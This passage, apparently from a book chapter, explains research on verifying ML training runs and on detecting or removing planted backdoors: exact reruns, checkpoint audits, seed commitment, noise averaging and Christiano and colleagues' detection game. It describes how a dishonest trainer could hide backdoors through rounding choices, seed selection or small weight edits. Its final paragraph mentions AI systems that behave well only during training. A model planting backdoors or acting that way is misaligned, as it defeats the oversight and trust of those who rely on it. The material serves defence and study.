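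Even honest runs of the same training often produce different weights. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and seed, and found that the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

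If an auditor tolerated small differences between runs, an attacker could hide a small edit among them, so Srivastava and colleagues made the runs match exactly. They calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally, two GPUs still get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001 when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that decision when its own value is close to the boundary.

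This worked for every pairing of the three GPU types. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log is a bigger burden. For ResNet-50 it took at least 91 megabytes per step, or some 7 terabytes over the full run of about 78,000 steps. The model's weights fill about 90 megabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions in each step.

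If the results differ, the two sides can find where their training runs first diverged. Each side keeps hashes of its weights at regular intervals. They compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a hash for each of 78,000 steps, about 17 comparisons identify the first disputed step. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only that step, which also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

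A dishonest trainer can choose which rounding direction to record in the log whenever it knows that the auditor's value will be near a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such cases are rare and that the trainer can only choose among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced. But 25 choices per step add up to about 2 million over the ResNet-50 run, and the researchers leave open what a patient trainer could do with them.

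### Checking part of the record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that verified every model by repeating its whole training run would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They propose that the trainer hand over its data, code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then reruns only a few segments between checkpoints, and uses a test that requires less computation to decide which segments look suspicious.

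The test that needs little computation relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it hasn't seen. This advantage fades as training continues, so each checkpoint should show the largest advantage on the data that the trainer claims to have used just before saving it. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the auditor reruns. Choi and colleagues saw the effect in a GPT-2 model they trained and in published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion weights.

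The test caught simulated trainers who had spliced two runs together or invented checkpoints to fill a gap. It can't detect data the trainer leaves off the list, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and rerunning it exposed the addition. But they concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and that the method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to poison their largest model made up a far smaller share of its training text than any addition in these tests. Small edits to the weights, such as those Lazarus makes, could also pass as hardware noise.

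The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance. Reinforcement learning is an important stage in training most modern assistants.

### Proofs without a trusted auditor

Both methods require the trainer to show its data and weights to an outsider. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, Snoogle could keep them private and still prove to the bank that it followed the agreed procedure.

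Verified training is difficult to use because the proofs take so long to generate. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step, including the audit. At 22 minutes a step, one pass through 50,000 pictures would take about 48 days, and training usually needs many passes. Proof generation has probably become faster since 2024, but it would have to become vastly faster before anyone could prove the training of a large language model this way.

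| Method | Largest model in the tests | Cost | What a dishonest trainer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking part of the record (Choi and colleagues, 2023) | 1 billion weights | 1.3 per cent of training, plus reruns | Small additions to the data and small edits to the weights |
| Exact rerun (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) | 117 million weights | 1.3 to 1.7 times normal training time for the auditor, plus the log | Poison in the declared data |
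| Zero-knowledge proof (2024) | 10 million weights | 22 minutes for a step of 16 pictures | Poison in the agreed data |

Another option is to train the model inside a protected part of a chip, which signs a statement of what it ran. This slows training, and the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Such barriers can fail, as they did when Midnight Blue extracted the TETRA ciphers from a protected part of a radio's chip.

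### Who chooses the seed

Even a perfect proof of training does not rule out the random Fourier feature backdoor of 2022 if the trainer chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them honestly, or that several servers generate them together.

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the trainer hashes every item of training data, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed that others can verify. A public generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer can no longer design the starting weights, but it can still choose among 2³² (about 4.3 billion) seeds. It can generate more seeds by making a small change to the data, such as deleting a comma.

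Cryptographers have studied this kind of freedom in elliptic-curve standards. In the BADA55 project, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues acted as a saboteur who must justify a curve's constants with a respectable-looking rule. Such a rule can use different familiar numbers, hash functions and ways of converting the output, and each combination gives a different curve. By trying many combinations, they produced a curve that had a plausible public derivation and a constant containing the hexadecimal digits BADA55. They estimated that a saboteur could use the same method to find a curve with a weakness that affects only one curve in a million.

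The random Fourier feature backdoor is much rarer than that among honest seeds. In the main test of Collins and colleagues, all 1,200 features had to respond to the key in nearly the same way. For any fixed key, about 240 features would do so by chance, to within 0.1 of a half. The best of 4.3 billion seeds would have roughly 330 such features, and the best of 2⁶⁴ would have only about 375. A hashed seed therefore stops this backdoor, even if the trainer can try many seeds.

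Verified training does less against a trainer with a modest aim. Suppose the trainer, Snoogle, wants the classifier to approve a friend whose application is borderline. Models trained honestly from different seeds will disagree about such cases, so Snoogle can train a few and deliver one that approves the friend, and every record of that model's training run would be genuine.

A jointly generated seed removes this choice. Snoogle and the bank first fix the data and code. Snoogle then picks a secret number and sends the bank a hash of it, combined with enough random padding that the bank can't guess the number. The bank announces its own number, Snoogle reveals its number, and they add the two together. If Snoogle picked 6 and the bank 7, and they keep only the last digit, the seed is 3. Snoogle can't change its 6 after seeing the 7, because the hash would no longer match. It could still refuse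 to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the contract should treat refusal as a failed audit.

For a model that the public will use, several organisations could contribute numbers to the seed in the same way. The seed is random as long as one of them is honest. If they are in different countries, no single government can easily compel them all.

### What a matching rerun can't rule out

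Rerunning the training on poisoned data reproduces the backdoor. If the training examples teach the classifier to approve anyone with a certain middle name, the auditor's copy will have the same backdoor and the same hash. Publishing the data still helps, because it puts the poisoned examples in a permanent record where anyone can look for them.

Verified training also requires an agreed procedure to check. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that it suits a client who needs only computing power. If the client also relies on the trainer's expertise, the trainer chooses the method and data, and could choose ones that contain a weakness.

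Within these limits, verified training can expose a trainer who secretly alters the weights, the code or the random numbers. It also helps against a trainer acting under a secret government order, because the trainer would have to publish records that don't reproduce the model or stop publishing records, and customers could notice either. But the government could instead ask the trainer to add poisoned examples to the training data, and rerunning the training on that data would reproduce the backdoored model.

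Comparing the finished file's hash with the hash of the auditor's result also shows whether an intruder has edited the file. It doesn't detect data altered before training, because the two hashes still match.

### Training the model further

A client who receives a model without a trustworthy record can try to erase any backdoor by training the model a little more. The signature backdoor of 2022 usually survives this because ordinary inputs never set off its check.

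Having three copies of a network vote protects every weight, but only against adjustments calculated from the network's outputs. Many trainers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the outputs, so it would change even a protected network. That change would not necessarily disable the backdoor before it damaged the classifier.

In the random Fourier feature network, the key works with any final-layer weights, so retraining that layer doesn't remove the backdoor. The client would have to change the first layer too, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

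Training a new network to imitate the old one's answers would remove a signature check, but the client would then have to pay for most of a training run, which it was trying to avoid.

### Averaging over noise

The client can change the inputs instead of the model. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that makes many copies of an application, adds different random noise to each, and averages the classifier's scores. The noise disables a backdoor that relies on a plain signature, because changing a single digit of a signed application usually makes the signature invalid.

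They proved that, for scores between −1 and 1, the averaged scores of two inputs a distance D apart differ by at most about 3.84 × D/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 10 and D = 1, the limit is 0.38, so a change of that size can't raise an application's averaged score from −0.5 to above −0.12, and the bank still refuses it. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, however many numbers an application contains.

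The bound holds for any classifier, even one built maliciously, but accuracy is less certain. For inputs of d numbers, the average extra error is at most 2Lσ√d, where L measures how sharply the correct score changes between neighbouring inputs. With L = 0.001, σ = 10 and d = 100, this limit is 0.2. The bank can measure the actual extra error by testing the averaged classifier on its own data.

An attacker who knows σ can plan for it. A change five times as large raises the limit in the example from 0.38 to 1.9, which would turn almost any refusal into an approval. The attacker can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the classifier still recognises it after some digits have changed.

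Adding noise also fails when the attacker has a particular victim or customer in mind. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose supplier keeps a secret list of people the model must never flag. The supplier can make the model clear every tax return that resembles a listed person's. The model then clears all the noisy copies of such a return, so averaging its answers doesn't change the result. Few returns resemble any one person's, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

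### Removal without detection

The 2024 paper replaces nearby inputs with random ones, an idea from 1980s work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but a saboteur may have made it give a wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which gives 77, and 25 − 60, which gives 65 (because −35 and 65 differ by 100). The user then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, the correct answer to 17 + 25, without ever giving the program that sum.

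If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of questions, all three of its answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The saboteur could prevent this only by making the program wrong so often that an ordinary test would expose it.

The same trick works for some classifiers and scoring models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved it for data in which the correct answers nearly follow one of three kinds of function:

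- **Linear functions.** The correct score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The client queries two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the one it cares about, and extends the line.
- **Polynomials.** The client queries more points on the line and fits a curve through them.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** The inputs and answers are all yes or no. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a certain group of inputs contains an odd or even number of yeses. In a Fourier-heavy function, every parity that appears has at least a minimum weight. This covers decision trees that ask only a few questions.

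Suppose the score is linear and the client wants its value at position 0 on the line. The model gives 14 at position 4 and 20 at position 6. The score rises by 3 per position, so it must be 14 − (4 × 3) = 2 at position 0. The client repeats this with other pairs of positions and takes the median of the results. A backdoor at position 0 has no effect, because the client never queries that point.

But extending a line magnifies errors. If the model had given 20.2 instead of 20, the estimate would have been 1.6, doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4. The effect is much worse with many inputs. For 1,000 inputs, the basic theorem guarantees a score within 1 point only if the model is within 1/20,000 of a point on most inputs. A better version reduces the magnification if the errors in the real data are harmless noise. For polynomials of degree 2 with 100 inputs, errors can grow about 160,000-fold,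 ignoring constants.

The method for Fourier-heavy functions builds a new classifier. The client queries the suspect model to learn which parities matter, then calculates their weights from its own honest data. A backdoor that affects few inputs can't change the list of parities, so the new classifier is almost the same whatever the trainer planted. For shallow decision trees, this takes much less computation than the best known way of learning them from examples.

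But the suspect model must already be very accurate. The theorem for yes-or-no answers allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², where τ is the minimum weight. τ can't exceed 1, so the limit is never above 0.7 per cent, and the theorem doesn't cover a loan classifier that errs on 3 per cent of applications. For trees that make up to six tests on 64 inputs, τ may be as low as 1/32, which lowers the limit to about 7 errors per million.

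All three methods also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly across all possible inputs, which real loan applications are not. Linear functions are so easy to learn that a bank would have little reason to outsource the training. These results prove that a backdoor can be removed without being detected, but they are far from covering the models people buy.

No method of this kind can work for all data. If the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing a million of them gives no information about the next, and cleaning a model takes as much work as training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore make assumptions about the data but assume nothing about the model except its measured accuracy. It does not matter whether a dishonest trainer, a coerced trainer or a later intruder planted the backdoor, as long as none of them controls the data the client trusts.

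### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this is possible. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier, f, from an agreed family, and decides how ordinary inputs are distributed.
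2. Chance picks one of those inputs, t, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier, g, from the same family. It must disagree with f on t, but on no more than a small fraction, ε, of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or g with the trigger. The defender can read the whole classifier and must work out which pair it has.

The trigger t has to be random because otherwise f and g would be interchangeable. An attacker who knew t in advance could swap their roles, treating the doctored classifier as the original and the honest one as the backdoored version, and no defender could tell the difference.

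Given unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the family is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every combination of yes and no. For example, suppose each rule in a family approves every loan below some limit and refuses the rest. One rule approves a £5,000 loan and another refuses it, but no rule approves £5,000 and refuses £3,000, so this family's VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise.

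The defender wins by relearning the classifier. It labels a sample of ordinary inputs with the classifier it received, trains a new classifier on those labels, and runs the new one on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the received classifier's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The samples must be small enough that most contain none of the inputs on which f and g disagree. If ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, samples of 200,000 inputs keep the defender's error rate to about 1.5 per cent.

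A large neural network has a much higher VC dimension, which generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one ordinary input in billions. It would not cover a backdoor that affects one in a million, which is still too rare for most tests to detect.

The result changes when computing time is limited. A feasible defence exists if a feasible method can learn every classifier in the family from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if secure program obfuscation exists, no feasible defence works for the family of all programs of reasonable size. In their construction, the honest classifier's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker reverses the answer for the trigger t, removes the part of the key that would reveal the change, and obfuscates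 the program, so the defender can do no better than guess.

This result concerns classifiers whose outputs look random even without a backdoor, which nobody would buy to assess loans. It therefore rules out a universal defence but leaves room for defences for more useful families of classifiers. The researchers also note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, so records of how the trainer built a model can make detection feasible when the model alone is not enough.

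Decision trees allow a much faster defence than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about 0.1 per cent of random inputs to leaves that deep. A very rare backdoor has to use a deep leaf, so the defender can raise the alarm whenever an input reaches one. An alarm at 20 tests catches nearly all backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

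Like removal without detection, these defences work the same way regardless of who planted the backdoor. But their guarantees cover only random triggers, and real attackers usually choose theirs. Snoogle's signed applications, for example, would almost never occur among ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that relearning the classifier would expose them, though it might well do so because the new classifier would contain no signature check.

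Christiano and colleagues would like to extend the decision-tree method to other models by looking for unusual activity inside the model when it processes an input. They are partly interested in AI systems that might learn by themselves to behave well only during training. A counterexample by Thomas Read shows that checking each component separately isn't enough. Read constructed a logical formula with a backdoor in which every combination of signals that can reach a component occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single component.
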